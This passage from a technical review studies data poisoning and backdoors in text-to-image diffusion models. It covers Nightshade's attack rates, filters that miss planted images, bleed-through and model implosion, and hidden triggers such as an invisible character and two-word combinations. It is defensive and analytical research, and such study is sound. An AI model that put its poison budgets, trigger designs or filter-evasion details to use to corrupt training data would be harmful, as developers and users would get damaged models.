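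Further training on clean data did not remove the poison either. After 200,000 more clean pairs, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. A developer who discovers poison after an update therefore can't count on more clean data to repair the model, and returning to an earlier version may be safer. But 200,000 pairs is a small number for a commercial developer, and nobody seems to have tested whether the effect lasts through another hundred million.

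### The filters Shan and colleagues tested

Trainers can look for poison by calculating the loss of every new pair with a clean model and discarding the pairs with the highest losses. The loss should be high when the latent resembles a cat and the caption mentions a dog. But many harmless pairs from the web also have high losses, because their captions are vague or their pictures unusual. The filter missed too many Nightshade images to stop the attack, and a stricter threshold would have removed more of the unusual clean images, which a model needs to learn rare subjects.

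Another filter uses a model such as CLIP to compare each image with its caption, and removes pairs that don't match. This works well against mislabelled poison. In Shan and colleagues' test, 91% of the pairs it flagged were poison. With Nightshade, 63% of the flagged pairs were poison, and the filter caught only 47% of the poison images while flagging about 10% of the clean ones.

Shan and colleagues attribute the difference to what the two encoders learn to do. CLIP learns to match pictures with text and depends mostly on the overall subject, while a diffusion model's image encoder learns to preserve enough detail to rebuild the picture. A change optimised for the diffusion model's encoder may barely affect CLIP's, so CLIP still matches the altered photograph with "dog".

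The 63% also makes the filter look better than it would be in use, because planted images made up a much larger share of the test data than they would of a real training set. Suppose an update contains 200 Nightshade images and about 100,000 clean ones. At the rates above, the share of flagged images that are actually poison would be

$$\frac{0.47\times 200}{0.47\times 200+0.10\times 100{,}000}\approx 0.009$$

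The developer would throw away about 10,000 clean images to remove 94 planted ones. The remaining 106 planted images would still be enough for the attack to work, since about a hundred changed what all four models generated.

Recaptioning barely reduced the success of the attack. It removes false captions, but Nightshade's captions are true, and the captioning model usually still described the altered photograph as showing the targeted concept. Newer captioning models might do somewhat better because they often write long, detailed descriptions. Even when these mention the targeted concept, they would be less focused on it than the captions the attacker chose.

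Shan and colleagues also looked for outliers among the pairs' gradients, but this didn't reliably separate Nightshade images from clean ones either. Web data contain many unintentional errors and odd pictures, whose gradients are also unusual. In a small update, the planted images can also outnumber the clean ones for the same word, so the clean pairs may look like the outliers in that group.

### What a better filter would need

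An independent test by Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What's Pulling the Strings?*, was more encouraging for defenders. They took 500 image-caption pairs about dogs from a public collection, gave every image the caption "a photo of a dog", and then compared four ways of finding Nightshade images meant to poison Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Filter | Nightshade images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
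|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 16% | 11% |
| Match between caption and image | 89% | 19% |
| Comparison in the diffusion model's feature space | 100% | 16% |
| ConceptLens | 100% | 0.4% |

The loss filter did even worse than in Shan and colleagues' tests. The caption filter caught 89% of the Nightshade images instead of 47%, but it also flagged nearly twice as large a share of the clean ones. A looser threshold accounts for some of the difference, and the uniform captions probably helped too. When all the clean pairs have the same caption and subject, their scores should be similar, so a small drop is easier to detect than among the varied captions of a web collection.

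For the feature-space comparison, the researchers used the diffusion model to generate a new image from each caption and checked how much its features differed from those of the original image. This addresses the weakness of CLIP because the filter examines the image as the diffusion model does. The filter caught every planted image, but it also discarded 16% of the clean data, since a real photograph of a dog can differ from a generated one for many reasons unrelated to poisoning. A developer could hardly accept that loss. The method also requires a generated image for every caption. At one second per image, 1.2 billion captions would take about 38 years on a single processor, or two weeks on a thousand, which a large developer could afford.

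Chang and colleagues' method, ConceptLens, uses a separate model trained to relate images and text. It measures the overall similarity between image and caption, how confidently the model predicts a hidden caption word from the image, and which parts of the image the model links to each word. A statistical detector learns the normal range of these measurements from clean image-caption pairs and flags anything far outside it. The result suggests that a filter can work without the diffusion model's own encoder if it measures more than overall similarity, which qualifies Shan and colleagues' explanation for why CLIP fails.

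At the same rates, ConceptLens would remove all 200 planted images from the update in the earlier example, along with about 400 clean ones. It is unclear whether those rates would hold, because the detector was trained on clean photographs of dogs with one standard caption, while a developer has to screen thousands of subjects with captions of every kind. To use the method in the same way, the developer would need trusted examples for each subject or a detector that works across all of them.

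Whether a filter works can also depend on the encoder. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports tests of a poison filter for models that combine images and text, covering 19 attacks but apparently not Nightshade. With one version of CLIP, the filter caught all the poison from the BadCLIP++ attack, and with another version it caught 1%. For a different attack, the same change of encoder raised the share caught from 0% to over 99%. With either of two other encoders, the filter caught every poisoned example from the Shadowcast attack, but it wrongly flagged 50% of the clean data with one and 7% with the other. A filter that performs well in one test may therefore fail against an attacker who designs the images with a different encoder in mind. Combining several encoders might make this weakness harder to exploit.

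Lu and colleagues suggest another way to check what a model receives. A program first searches for images whose latents are suspiciously close to that of a known image. It then passes each suspect through the encoder and decoder and compares the result with the original. A good encoder and decoder should return nearly the same picture, so if a water bottle comes back with a letter "A" on it, the latent contains something that wasn't noticeable in the original. For Nightshade, only the second step would be directly useful, because the developer would not know which prototypes to search for. Nightshade's limit on visible changes may leave much of the dog in the latent, in which case the decoder would return a distorted dog rather than a clear cat. A filter would have to tell such distortions from the ordinary loss of detail.

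The altered pixels can also reveal poison. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the changes made by Nightshade and Glaze have a regular structure that a dedicated detector can learn to recognise. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues built such a detector in *LightShed* (2025), and the University of Cambridge reports its accuracy on Nightshade images as 99.98%. These detectors need example images altered by the tool they are meant to detect, so they may work less well against a new tool that alters images differently.

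Even a reliable Nightshade filter would miss some poison that looks correctly labelled. Chang and colleagues poisoned a model so that prompts with "cola" produced Pepsi, and ConceptLens could not find the planted pairs because Pepsi is a cola, so the labels were correct. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes a related attack that adds visible logos to training images. Filters that score each image separately miss these pairs, so the paper recommends comparing sets of images, which could show that one logo appears far too often.

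### Independent replications and newer models

Most of the evidence for Nightshade comes from its creators. The closest thing to an independent replication is an experiment by Lee and colleagues, who were testing a defence. They used the published Nightshade code but replaced the LPIPS limit with a cap on how much any single colour value could change, usually 8 out of 255. They report that this made the changes to the images more noticeable but the results more stable.

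Lee and colleagues fine-tuned an existing diffusion model on 10,000 images from LAION-Aesthetic. They tested four pairs of concepts (cake and car, cat and dog, hat and horse, and boat and bird), and each concept served once as the target and once as the destination. They generated 100 images from each trained model and counted the attack as successful on an image if its CLIP similarity to the prompt was below 0.25. With the standard encoder, the attack succeeded easily even when the share of planted images was small. In one example, a poisoned model drew a car when prompted for a cake.

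This confirms that the method works outside its creators' laboratory, but the experiment didn't test it in a full training set, and the small scale favoured the attacker. In some tests, 1% of the images were poison (100 of 10,000), ten times the share that 100 images would have in an update of 100,000. A set of 10,000 would contain only about ten clean pairs that mention dogs, given the word's usual frequency. The training program also used each image ten times.

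The experiment mainly tested whether a different encoder could block the attack. Lee and colleagues trained the standard encoder further on 100,000 images. At each step, a program altered the images to make their reconstructions as bad as possible, and the encoder then learned to produce good latents anyway. An extra loss term kept the latents of unaltered images close to those from the original encoder, so that the existing denoiser and decoder would still work. The training took about seven hours on four GPUs.

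With the new encoder, the attack success rate stayed low, even when the cap rose to a clearly visible 15 out of 255. The encoder and decoder also reconstructed ordinary photographs slightly better by most measures. On the MS-COCO photographs, FID fell from 8.79 to 7.92, though LPIPS rose from 0.14 to 0.15. If this result holds at larger scales, developers could protect a model without first finding the poison. However, an attacker who can download the new encoder can optimise images against it, and its resistance to images made for an older encoder may not extend to these.

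Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, reproduced only part of Nightshade. They planted 100 mislabelled photographs of pets instead of optimised images, and measured how far training moved the text vectors of prompts. The vectors for the poisoned word moved most, those for related prompts moved less, and those for unrelated prompts hardly moved. This measure can detect damage only if training changes the text encoder, which many developers keep fixed. It also doesn't show how often the model generated the wrong animal, so the experiment is weak evidence about Nightshade's success rate.

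Shan and colleagues poisoned four models from 2022 and 2023, and Shan's August 2025 dissertation covers the same four. No published experiment seems to have tested Nightshade on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, or repeated the original attack at its original scale. Silent Branding works when someone fine-tunes FLUX on the planted images, so newer models can still learn unwanted associations from a small set of images. But the logos it plants are visible, so it does not depend on misleading the encoder.

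Newer encoders might be harder to mislead. The encoder of Stable Diffusion 2 reduces an image of 256 by 256 pixels to 4,096 numbers, while that of Stable Diffusion 3 keeps 16,384. When an encoder preserves more of the picture, it is harder to give two images that look different nearly the same latent. But *BlurGuard* (2025) reports that perturbations computed directly against Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX disrupted attempts to edit the protected images. Each colour value could change by up to 16 out of 255, twice the usual cap in Lee and colleagues' experiment. So faint changes can still interfere with newer models, but spoiling a single edit is easier than changing what a word means. To change a word's meaning, the altered latents would have to resemble one particular destination concept closely and consistently enough to outweigh the clean pairs during training.

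## How damage spreads beyond the targeted word

A model poisoned into drawing cats for "dog" usually fails on "puppy" and "husky" too, an effect called bleed-through. If attackers poison hundreds of concepts at once, the damage can reach every prompt, and the model stops producing meaningful pictures, a failure that papers call implosion.

### Concepts with similar text vectors

To measure bleed-through, Shan and colleagues poisoned concepts in SDXL with Nightshade and tested the models on about 2,000 concepts. They grouped these by the straight-line distance between each concept's CLIP text vector and that of the poisoned concept. The percentages are the share of generated images in which CLIP no longer recognised the prompted concept.

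| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in the group | 100 planted images | 200 planted images | 300 planted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Clean models also fail up to 8% of the time, so the concepts in the last row show no sign of damage. The order of the other rows fits the earlier rule that an update for one word shifts another word in proportion to the overlap between their vectors.

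Increasing the number of planted images from 100 to 300 raises the failure rate more for neighbouring concepts than for the target. Suppose a model generates one picture for each of the 70 concepts within a distance of 9 from the target. At these rates, about 24 of the pictures would be wrong with 100 planted images and about 45 with 300, compared with three or four for an undamaged model. The target's failure rate rises only from 85% to 97%.

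The CLIP classifier probably misses some of the damage. Shan and colleagues asked people to rate pictures that CLIP still recognised as the poisoned concept, such as a dog with six legs. People rated only 40% of them as usable after 25 planted images and 20% after 50. Pictures of neighbouring concepts may get worse in the same way before CLIP stops recognising them.

Users can't easily avoid the problem by rewording a prompt. Replacing "dog" with "big puppy" doesn't help, because the attack also affects "puppy". Adding detail doesn't help either. With 200 planted images, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time on prompts such as "a blue dog" or "back view of a dog", and over 80% of the time on prompts of more than 30 words.

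The choice of captions also affects how far the damage spreads. When Shan and colleagues also allowed captions that were close in meaning to the targeted word but didn't contain it, the failure rate at distances of 6 to 9 rose from 22% to 32% with 100 images, while the rate for the targeted word stayed about the same. Some of these captions name the neighbouring concepts, so these planted pairs train the model on those concepts directly.

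### Fantasy art and Michael Whelan

Bleed-through can also reach phrases whose text vectors are far from that of the poisoned phrase. Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art" in SDXL with 200 images. The poisoning also spoiled pictures generated from the prompts "dragon" and "a painting by Michael Whelan", a well-known fantasy and science fiction artist, although neither prompt mentions fantasy art. Pictures in the style of Van Gogh changed little.

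"Dragon" names an object and "fantasy art" a genre, so their text vectors are far apart, and the rule about overlapping vectors predicts that poisoning one will have little effect on the other. The damage probably spreads between them because the model learned both from similar pictures. Many images of dragons are fantasy art, as are many of Whelan's paintings, so the phrases may activate the same features deeper in the denoiser. Planted pairs that change how the denoiser uses those features would then affect every phrase that activates them. Shan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

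A larger test of this effect covered 195 artists and 28 styles. After a style such as cubism was poisoned, the prompts named only an artist, as in "a painting by Picasso". With 200 planted images, CLIP failed to detect the artist's usual style in 91% to 96% of the pictures, depending on the model. With 100 planted images, the range was 77% to 81%.

The increase suggests a real effect, but the rates are hard to interpret without a result for artists' names in a clean model. Picasso painted in several styles, and the list of styles includes cubism, analytical cubism and synthetic cubism separately, so CLIP could count a good imitation of Picasso as a failure.

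### Bleed-through when there are no clean pairs

This spread can make an attack easier to notice. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 to produce hateful memes for an ordinary prompt such as "a photo of a cat". Twenty meme images were enough in every case they tried, and five were enough in some. But other prompts also began to produce memes, and the FID on ordinary MS-COCO captions rose significantly. The effect was worse for prompts whose concepts were more similar to the targeted one.

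These numbers can't be compared directly with Nightshade's because Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the fine-tuning. Their basic attack trained the model only on the memes, repeating each one 40 times, so no clean pairs offset their effect.

Adding clean pairs for a similar concept reduced the spread. In one case, the rise in FID was 82% smaller than in the basic attack. The model drew the similar concept correctly again, which supports the earlier prediction that clean pairs for a related word protect it during training. Some other prompts close to that concept also recovered, which shows that the protection spreads to neighbouring concepts as the damage does.

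### Why average scores can hide the damage

A developer who checks only average quality could easily miss bleed-through. In Shan and colleagues' test with 100 planted images, bleed-through affected dozens of concepts, but the failure rate across all 2,000 works out at about 6%, compared with 5% for the undamaged group.

Chen and Zhu make the same argument about attacks on the text encoder. In one backdoor they studied, the attacker trained Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder to turn pictures black and white whenever a certain character appeared in the prompt. The model should have worked normally without that character, but when Chen and Zhu asked for "a black and white photo of a cat", they got a colour picture.

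They measured how far each attack had moved a prompt's vector, using 1 minus the cosine similarity between the vectors from the clean and altered encoders. For the black-and-white attack, the vectors for prompts about related styles moved 9.4 times as far on average as those for neutral prompts. The ratio was 3.2 for an attack that used blur and 1.5 for one that used dogs. Shan and colleagues likewise found that mislabelled poison corrupts styles more easily than objects, which they attribute to a style affecting the whole picture.

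Chen and Zhu suggest that the training stretches the space around the target. It pulls prompts with the trigger towards the target's vector while trying to leave ordinary prompts alone, so the target itself moves little but its surroundings become distorted. To test this, they compared each prompt $x_0$ with $M$ nearby prompts $x_i$:

$$g(x_0)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\lVert\Delta f(x_i)-\Delta f(x_0)\rVert_2}{\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_0)\rVert_2}$$

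Here $f(x)$ is a prompt's vector in the clean encoder and $\Delta f(x)$ is how much the attack changes it. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) If the attack shifted every prompt's vector identically, $g$ would be 0. A value of 0.5 means the distortion is half as large as the original distance between the prompts. $g$ was higher around related styles than around neutral prompts, and the changes were concentrated in a few directions.

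Planted images can't distort a text encoder that stays fixed during training, so this mechanism doesn't explain bleed-through from Nightshade. But the problem with averages applies to both. A developer has to test many prompts close to a suspected target to find such damage.

### Many attacks on one model

A few separate attacks can work in the same model at once. Shan and colleagues poisoned "dog" to produce cats and "fantasy art" to produce impressionism, using 100 images for each. A prompt that mentioned both produced a cat in an impressionist style.

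Hundreds of attacks had a very different result. Shan and colleagues poisoned randomly chosen nouns in SDXL with 100 Nightshade images each, then generated pictures from 20,000 ordinary captions. The share of poisoned images below is a range because the paper gives two figures for the number of clean pairs, 50,000 and 100,000.

| Model | Planted images | Share of the update | CLIP similarity to the prompt | FID |
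|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean SDXL | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 concepts poisoned | 10,000 | 9–17% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 concepts poisoned | 25,000 | 20–33% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 concepts poisoned | 50,000 | 33–50% | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Random noise, for comparison | – | – | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 250 concepts poisoned, the model generated noticeably worse pictures even for the prompts "a person" and "a painting", which no attack had targeted. With 500 to 1,000 poisoned, its pictures looked like noise.

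A much smaller share of poisoned images damaged the model trained from scratch on a million clean pairs. With 500 concepts poisoned, the 50,000 planted images made up about 5% of its training set, and its FID rose from 17.2 to 36.1. But 50,000 images is still hundreds of times as many as Nightshade needs for a single word.

Overlapping bleed-through could account for some of this. On average, 18 of the 2,000 concepts in the earlier test were within a distance of 6 from the poisoned one. If that is typical, then after attacks on 250 random concepts, an average word has

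$$250\times\frac{18}{2000}\approx 2.3$$

poisoned concepts within that distance, and only about one word in ten has none. Most words would therefore suffer some damage even if each attack affected only its own neighbourhood.

But Ding and colleagues saw pictures of seashells and balloons turn into noise even though neither word was within a distance of 4.8 of any poisoned concept. Weaker effects from more distant concepts may have added up, or the attacks may have damaged something that all prompts depend on.

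### Training as the alignment of two graphs

Ding and colleagues model implosion mathematically by treating training as matching two graphs, one for text and one for images. Each point in a graph is a text or image vector, and the connections between points represent how similar they are. The training pairs show which text point belongs with which image point, and the diffusion model has to learn a mapping that also works for other prompts.

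Their measure of how hard this is, alignment difficulty, has two terms. For a training set $\mathcal T$ of $N$ pairs, each with an image $x_i$ and a caption $y_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{AD}(\mathcal T)=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i D_{\text{img:txt}}(x_i,y_i)+\frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\big|D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k)-D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\big|$$

The first term is the average distance between an image and its own caption. A cat picture with the caption "a dog" raises it. The second term compares image-caption pairs with each other. If two captions are similar, their images should be similar too, so a cat picture and a dog picture both captioned "a dog" raise this term. Ding and colleagues use cosine distances between CLIP vectors, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and set the weight $\alpha$ to 0.8, so the first term counts more.

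Their theorem states that when clean examples of different concepts are well separated, there is a way to choose the poison so that alignment difficulty rises with the number of poisoned concepts. The proof uses a simplified training set in which every concept has $n$ pairs. The attacker replaces $m$ of them in each of $C_P$ concepts and gives each poisoned concept a different destination. All distances are 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, so a clean set has a difficulty of 0. For the poisoned set,

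$$\mathrm{AD}\ge\alpha\,\frac{mC_P}{N}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{4m(n-m)C_P}{N^2}$$

The first part counts the planted pairs, each with a mismatch of 1, and the second part counts conflicts between pairs. Each planted image differs from the $n-m$ clean images left under the same word, and it matches at least $n-m$ images of the destination concept, whose captions use a different word. The sum counts each conflict twice, once in each direction, which gives the factor of 4.

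Both parts grow with $C_P$, so the theorem holds, but the first part is $\alpha$ times the share of planted pairs. Suppose a set of 50,000 pairs covers 1,000 concepts equally, and the attacker replaces 40 of the 50 pairs in each of 500 concepts. The first part is 0.32 and the second is about 0.00006. The proof therefore mainly shows that more mislabelled pairs make a training set less consistent, but it doesn't show that spreading the same number of planted pairs over more concepts does much more damage.

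The theorem also doesn't involve a neural network. Ding and colleagues conjecture that implosion happens once the difficulty exceeds what the model can learn, when its output for a prompt becomes a weighted average of conflicting images, with little meaningful content. They can't give a threshold because it depends on the model and the data. They also conjecture that poisoning one concept barely changes the difficulty, so the model learns the false association as easily as it would learn a true one.

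### How the model compares with the experiments

To test these ideas, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 image-text pairs. They chose common nouns to poison, assigned each a random destination concept, and planted only 40 images per poisoned concept. They generated images of 1,000 concepts, some poisoned and some not. An image counted as accurate if its CLIP similarity to the prompt was above 0.236, a level that 90% of a clean model's images reach.

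| Concepts poisoned | Share of all pairs | Difficulty, mislabelled | Accuracy, mislabelled | Difficulty, clean-label | Accuracy, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 0.90 | 0.441 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 0.65 | 0.446 | 0.73 |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 0.43 | 0.453 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 0.36 | 0.465 | 0.57 |

Forty images per concept sounds like a weak attack, but over 500 concepts the images add up:

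$$\frac{500\times40}{50{,}000}=40\%$$

To cause the collapse in the last row, the attackers would have had to supply 20,000 of the 50,000 training pairs, which is not a small change in the data.

Smaller shares of poison also did considerable damage, especially to other models. With mislabelled poison in 8% of the pairs, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.56 on SDXL. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, accuracy fell only from 0.91 to 0.85, but many pictures were just a block of colour. The share of pictures that were both accurate and attractive, according to an automatic score, dropped from 89% to 18%. Ding and colleagues suspect these models' decoders handle unusual latents poorly.

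Ding and colleagues correctly predicted that, within each type of poison, accuracy falls as alignment difficulty rises. But the measure provides little information beyond the poison share. For mislabelled pairs, its first term rises almost exactly in proportion to the share. Its second term falls slightly, although the theorem predicts a rise for its simplified dataset. The researchers attribute this discrepancy to random destinations, whose effects can cancel out, and to the complexity of real data.

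The measure also ranks the two types of poison incorrectly. Clean-label poison in 500 concepts gives a slightly lower difficulty than mislabelled poison in 100 concepts (0.465 compared with 0.470), yet it leaves the model less accurate (0.57 compared with 0.65). This is probably because the measure is calculated from CLIP vectors, which Nightshade's perturbations barely affect, rather than from the latents on which the denoiser trains.

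The damage seems to involve something more general than bleed-through. When Ding and colleagues put 1% poison into a single concept, accuracy was 0.12 for that concept and 0.83 for unpoisoned ones. When they mislabelled 500 concepts, accuracy was 0.37 for the poisoned concepts and 0.34 for the rest. If the damage came only from nearby poisoned words, accuracy should have been lowest for the poisoned words themselves.

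A large share of wrong labels doesn't always cause implosion, though. The pictures Na and colleagues generated stayed realistic with 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong. Ding and colleagues also found no implosion on CIFAR-10, even with a third of the pairs mislabelled. They suggest that ten simple classes are easy enough for the model to learn despite the conflicts. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy collapsed from 0.74 to 0.17, but only when all 5,000 fine-tuning pairs were mislabelled.

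The variety of targeted concepts may therefore matter as well as the share of poisoned data. Ding and colleagues always planted a fixed number of pairs per concept, so the total number of pairs rose with the number of concepts. A direct test would keep the total fixed and vary only the number of concepts.

### Training on a model's own images

An image generator can also deteriorate without an attacker, so a drop in quality after an update does not prove poisoning. Bohacek and Farid (2023), in *Nepotistically Trained Generative-AI Models Collapse*, found that retraining such a model on even small amounts of its own output distorts the pictures it produces.

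This finding also suggests that some of the decline in the implosion experiments could come from training the model on its own images rather than from the false captions. Ding and colleagues generated their mislabelled images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned the same model on them. These images made up 40% of the most heavily poisoned set. Fine-tuning on the same images with correct captions would separate the two effects.

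It probably doesn't explain everything, because the clean-label poison, which consisted of altered versions of existing images, still reduced accuracy to 0.57. Ding and colleagues also distinguish implosion from the gradual collapse that Shumailov and colleagues found when models train repeatedly on their own output. That collapse took many training rounds, possibly hundreds, whereas poisoning takes effect in one.

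### Many changes without implosion

More recent work suggests that a model can learn hundreds of false associations and still work normally. *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated eight attackers who fine-tune the same copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another, adding 500 backdoors in total. Each backdoor replaces one concept with another, but only if the prompt also contains a trigger word.

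One method preserves each word's usual meaning by choosing triggers that interfere little with other concepts and training on ordinary prompts at the same time. CLIP classified 93% of the pictures generated from prompts without triggers as correct, compared with 96% for the original model, and FID rose only from 18.7 to 20.1.

This is much easier than changing what common words mean, and the attackers have full control of the fine-tuning. But the result shows that the number of false associations alone doesn't determine whether a model implodes. Conflicts among those associations and with what the model has already learned seem to matter more.

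Wang and colleagues also ran Nightshade in the same setting. With 500 concept pairs, accuracy on prompts without triggers fell to 57%, but FID rose only to 21.6, far below the 47.4 that Shan and colleagues reported for SDXL. The images apparently stayed fairly realistic but often showed the wrong thing. The two experiments used different models and training procedures, so it is unclear why only one produced images close to noise.

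### Recovery after poisoning

More training on clean data repairs an imploded model only partly. Ding and colleagues took the model with 500 clean-label concepts and fine-tuned it again on clean pairs:

| Clean pairs in the second fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 |
| 5,000 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.70 |
| 20,000 | 0.72 |
| 30,000 | 0.73 |
| Original clean model | 0.90 |

The first 10,000 pairs recovered about 40% of the lost accuracy, and the next 20,000 only another 10%. A much longer run might recover more, but Ding and colleagues conclude that returning to the last clean version of the model is probably more efficient. Similarly, Shan and colleagues found that 200,000 clean pairs left most of the damage from a single poisoned concept.

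Reverting works only if the developer has kept an earlier version and knows it is clean. Implosion is hard to miss, so the developer would probably discover it soon after the update that caused it. But damage to one word and its neighbours could go unnoticed through several updates, and reverting would then discard everything the model had learned since the last clean version.

The developer also has to remove the poison before training on the new data again. Ding and colleagues found that a CLIP filter strict enough to remove half of the clean-label poison would also remove 21% of the clean pairs. Applied to the set with 20,000 planted pairs and 30,000 clean ones, it would leave

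$$\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}000+23{,}700}\approx 30\%$$

poison, down from 40%. If the planted images arrived in one batch, discarding the whole batch may be safer than filtering it.

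## Hidden triggers planted through training data

An attacker who wants to change what a model generates for "dog" has to plant image-caption pairs that outweigh the real pictures of dogs in the training data, and the damage then spreads to related words such as "puppy". A backdoor can largely avoid both problems because it changes the output only when a prompt contains a trigger, and the attacker can choose a trigger that clean captions almost never contain.

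### Why a rare trigger is easy to learn

If $m$ planted captions and $n$ clean captions contain the trigger, the planted share of the trigger's pairs is $m/(m+n)$. Concept sparsity keeps $n$ fairly small even for common words. For a made-up word, $n$ is zero, so the planted share is 100% however large the training set is.

A toy model shows why ordinary prompts can stay intact. Suppose that each word simply adds its own contribution to the picture. Clean pairs teach the model that "dog" should give a dog, $D$, and planted pairs teach it that "dog" plus the trigger should give a cat, $C$:

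$$v_{\text{dog}}=D,\qquad v_{\text{dog}}+v_{\text{trigger}}=C$$

Setting $v_{\text{trigger}}=C-D$ satisfies both equations, so the model can learn the planted pairs without getting worse on the clean ones. Poisoning "dog" without a trigger requires $v_{\text{dog}}$ to equal $D$ and $C$ at once, which is impossible. Real text encoders mix information between words, so the effects of "dog" and the trigger are less separate in practice.

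The trigger still has to appear often enough in the training data. Souly and colleagues' attack on language models worked with 250 planted documents but failed with 100.

*Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) lists triggers from published attacks, including the made-up word "migmnekko", the phrase "beautiful dog" and an invisible character. The invisible character comes from the BadT2I attack, which *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023) introduced. According to that paper, the character has no meaning and people can't see it, but text encoders still register it.

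A developer is unlikely to find such a trigger by trying prompts. They could feasibly generate ten pictures for each of the 22,833 words that Shan and colleagues counted in LAION-Aesthetic, or about 228,000 pictures. But if the trigger combines two of these words, there are about 261 million pairs to test, which would take about 2.6 billion pictures at ten per pair.

### Attacks that need more than planted data

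Pan and colleagues compared five early backdoor attacks and found that all five changed the training objective as well as the data. BadT2I did so too, although its paper's title includes the words "data poisoning". Three others, BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, also changed the process that generates pictures. Later attacks such as EvilEdit skip training and edit the cross-attention matrices of a finished model.

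In BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, the trigger is a pattern in the starting noise rather than the prompt. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) argues that such attacks have little practical value because an attacker can't access the starting noise on someone else's machine.

The same objection applies to *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026), an attack that works with very little poisoned data. Truong and Le first searched for a noise pattern that already steered the clean model towards the attacker's picture, so that training had less to change. They then fine-tuned models on CIFAR-10 with different shares of poisoned images. The table compares TooBad's attack success rate, here the share of triggered outputs that match the attacker's picture, with VillanDiffusion's.

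| Poisoned share | VillanDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (about 100 images) | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 99% |

The result shows how much the choice of trigger matters, but it is little evidence of what someone who can only post pictures online could do. Truong and Le assume that the attacker fine-tunes the model and then publishes it. Such an attacker can use any share of poison, so the main benefit is faster training. With 5% poison, TooBad needed about 5 passes through the data, while the older attacks needed 30 to 50 passes with 10% poison.

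### Two common words as one trigger

Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, showed that planted data alone can create a backdoor that ordinary users activate by accident. Their attacker adds image-text pairs to the fine-tuning data and knows which type of model the developer uses, but has no access to the training process. The trigger is a combination of two common words, such as "president" and "writing". When a prompt contains both, the picture still matches the prompt but also has features the user didn't ask for, such as a bald head and a red tie.

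Naseh and colleagues used 400 poisoned pictures, which they could produce for $12 to $18. They also included clean pictures for each trigger word on its own, so that the model would learn to react only when both words appeared together. The table shows how often the unrequested features appeared in pictures from SDXL before and after the attack.

| Trigger words | Planted feature | Neither word in the prompt | One word | Both words |
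|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | bald, red tie | 0% → 0% | 4% → 10% | 12% → 65% |
| Chinese, eating | old person | 12% → 14% | 28% → 36% | 44% → 69% |
| professor, cinematic | female professor | 6% → 7% | 15% → 49% | 9% → 69% |

The first backdoor stayed mostly hidden until both words appeared, but with the third, one word alone raised the rate from 15% to 49%. A developer who compared pictures of professors before and after fine-tuning would probably notice. In the second, the clean model already drew an old person 44% of the time, so the attack added only 25 percentage points.

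The planted captions are true but leave out the feature, and Naseh and colleagues kept only pairs that passed a common CLIP filter. Detailed recaptioning might weaken this attack more than it weakens Nightshade. If the new captions mention the bald head and the red tie, the model can learn to associate those features with those words instead of with the trigger. Naseh and colleagues don't test this in their main results.

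### Copies assembled from parts

In *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used planted data to make a model reproduce a picture that was never in its training set. The attacker owns the copyright to the picture and wants grounds to sue the developer. Each planted image shows one element of the picture in a new scene, with a caption that correctly describes that element. The trigger is a prompt that lists all the elements, typically four or five, which the model combines into an image close to the original.

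A copy-detection model scored each output's similarity to the original, and a score above 0.5 counted as a copy. Even the planted image closest to each original scored about 0.44 on average. The results below come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over 20 target pictures.

| Planted images | Clean images | Planted share | Outputs that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.2% |
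| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.7% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.9% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.6% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.7% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.1% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0% |

A success rate of 1.1% may be enough for this attacker, who can generate a hundred pictures and needs only one copy as evidence. The success rate depends on the share of training images that are planted, rather than their number. In a set of 10,000, 36 planted images worked almost as well as 118 in a set of 30,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for language models, where success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share.

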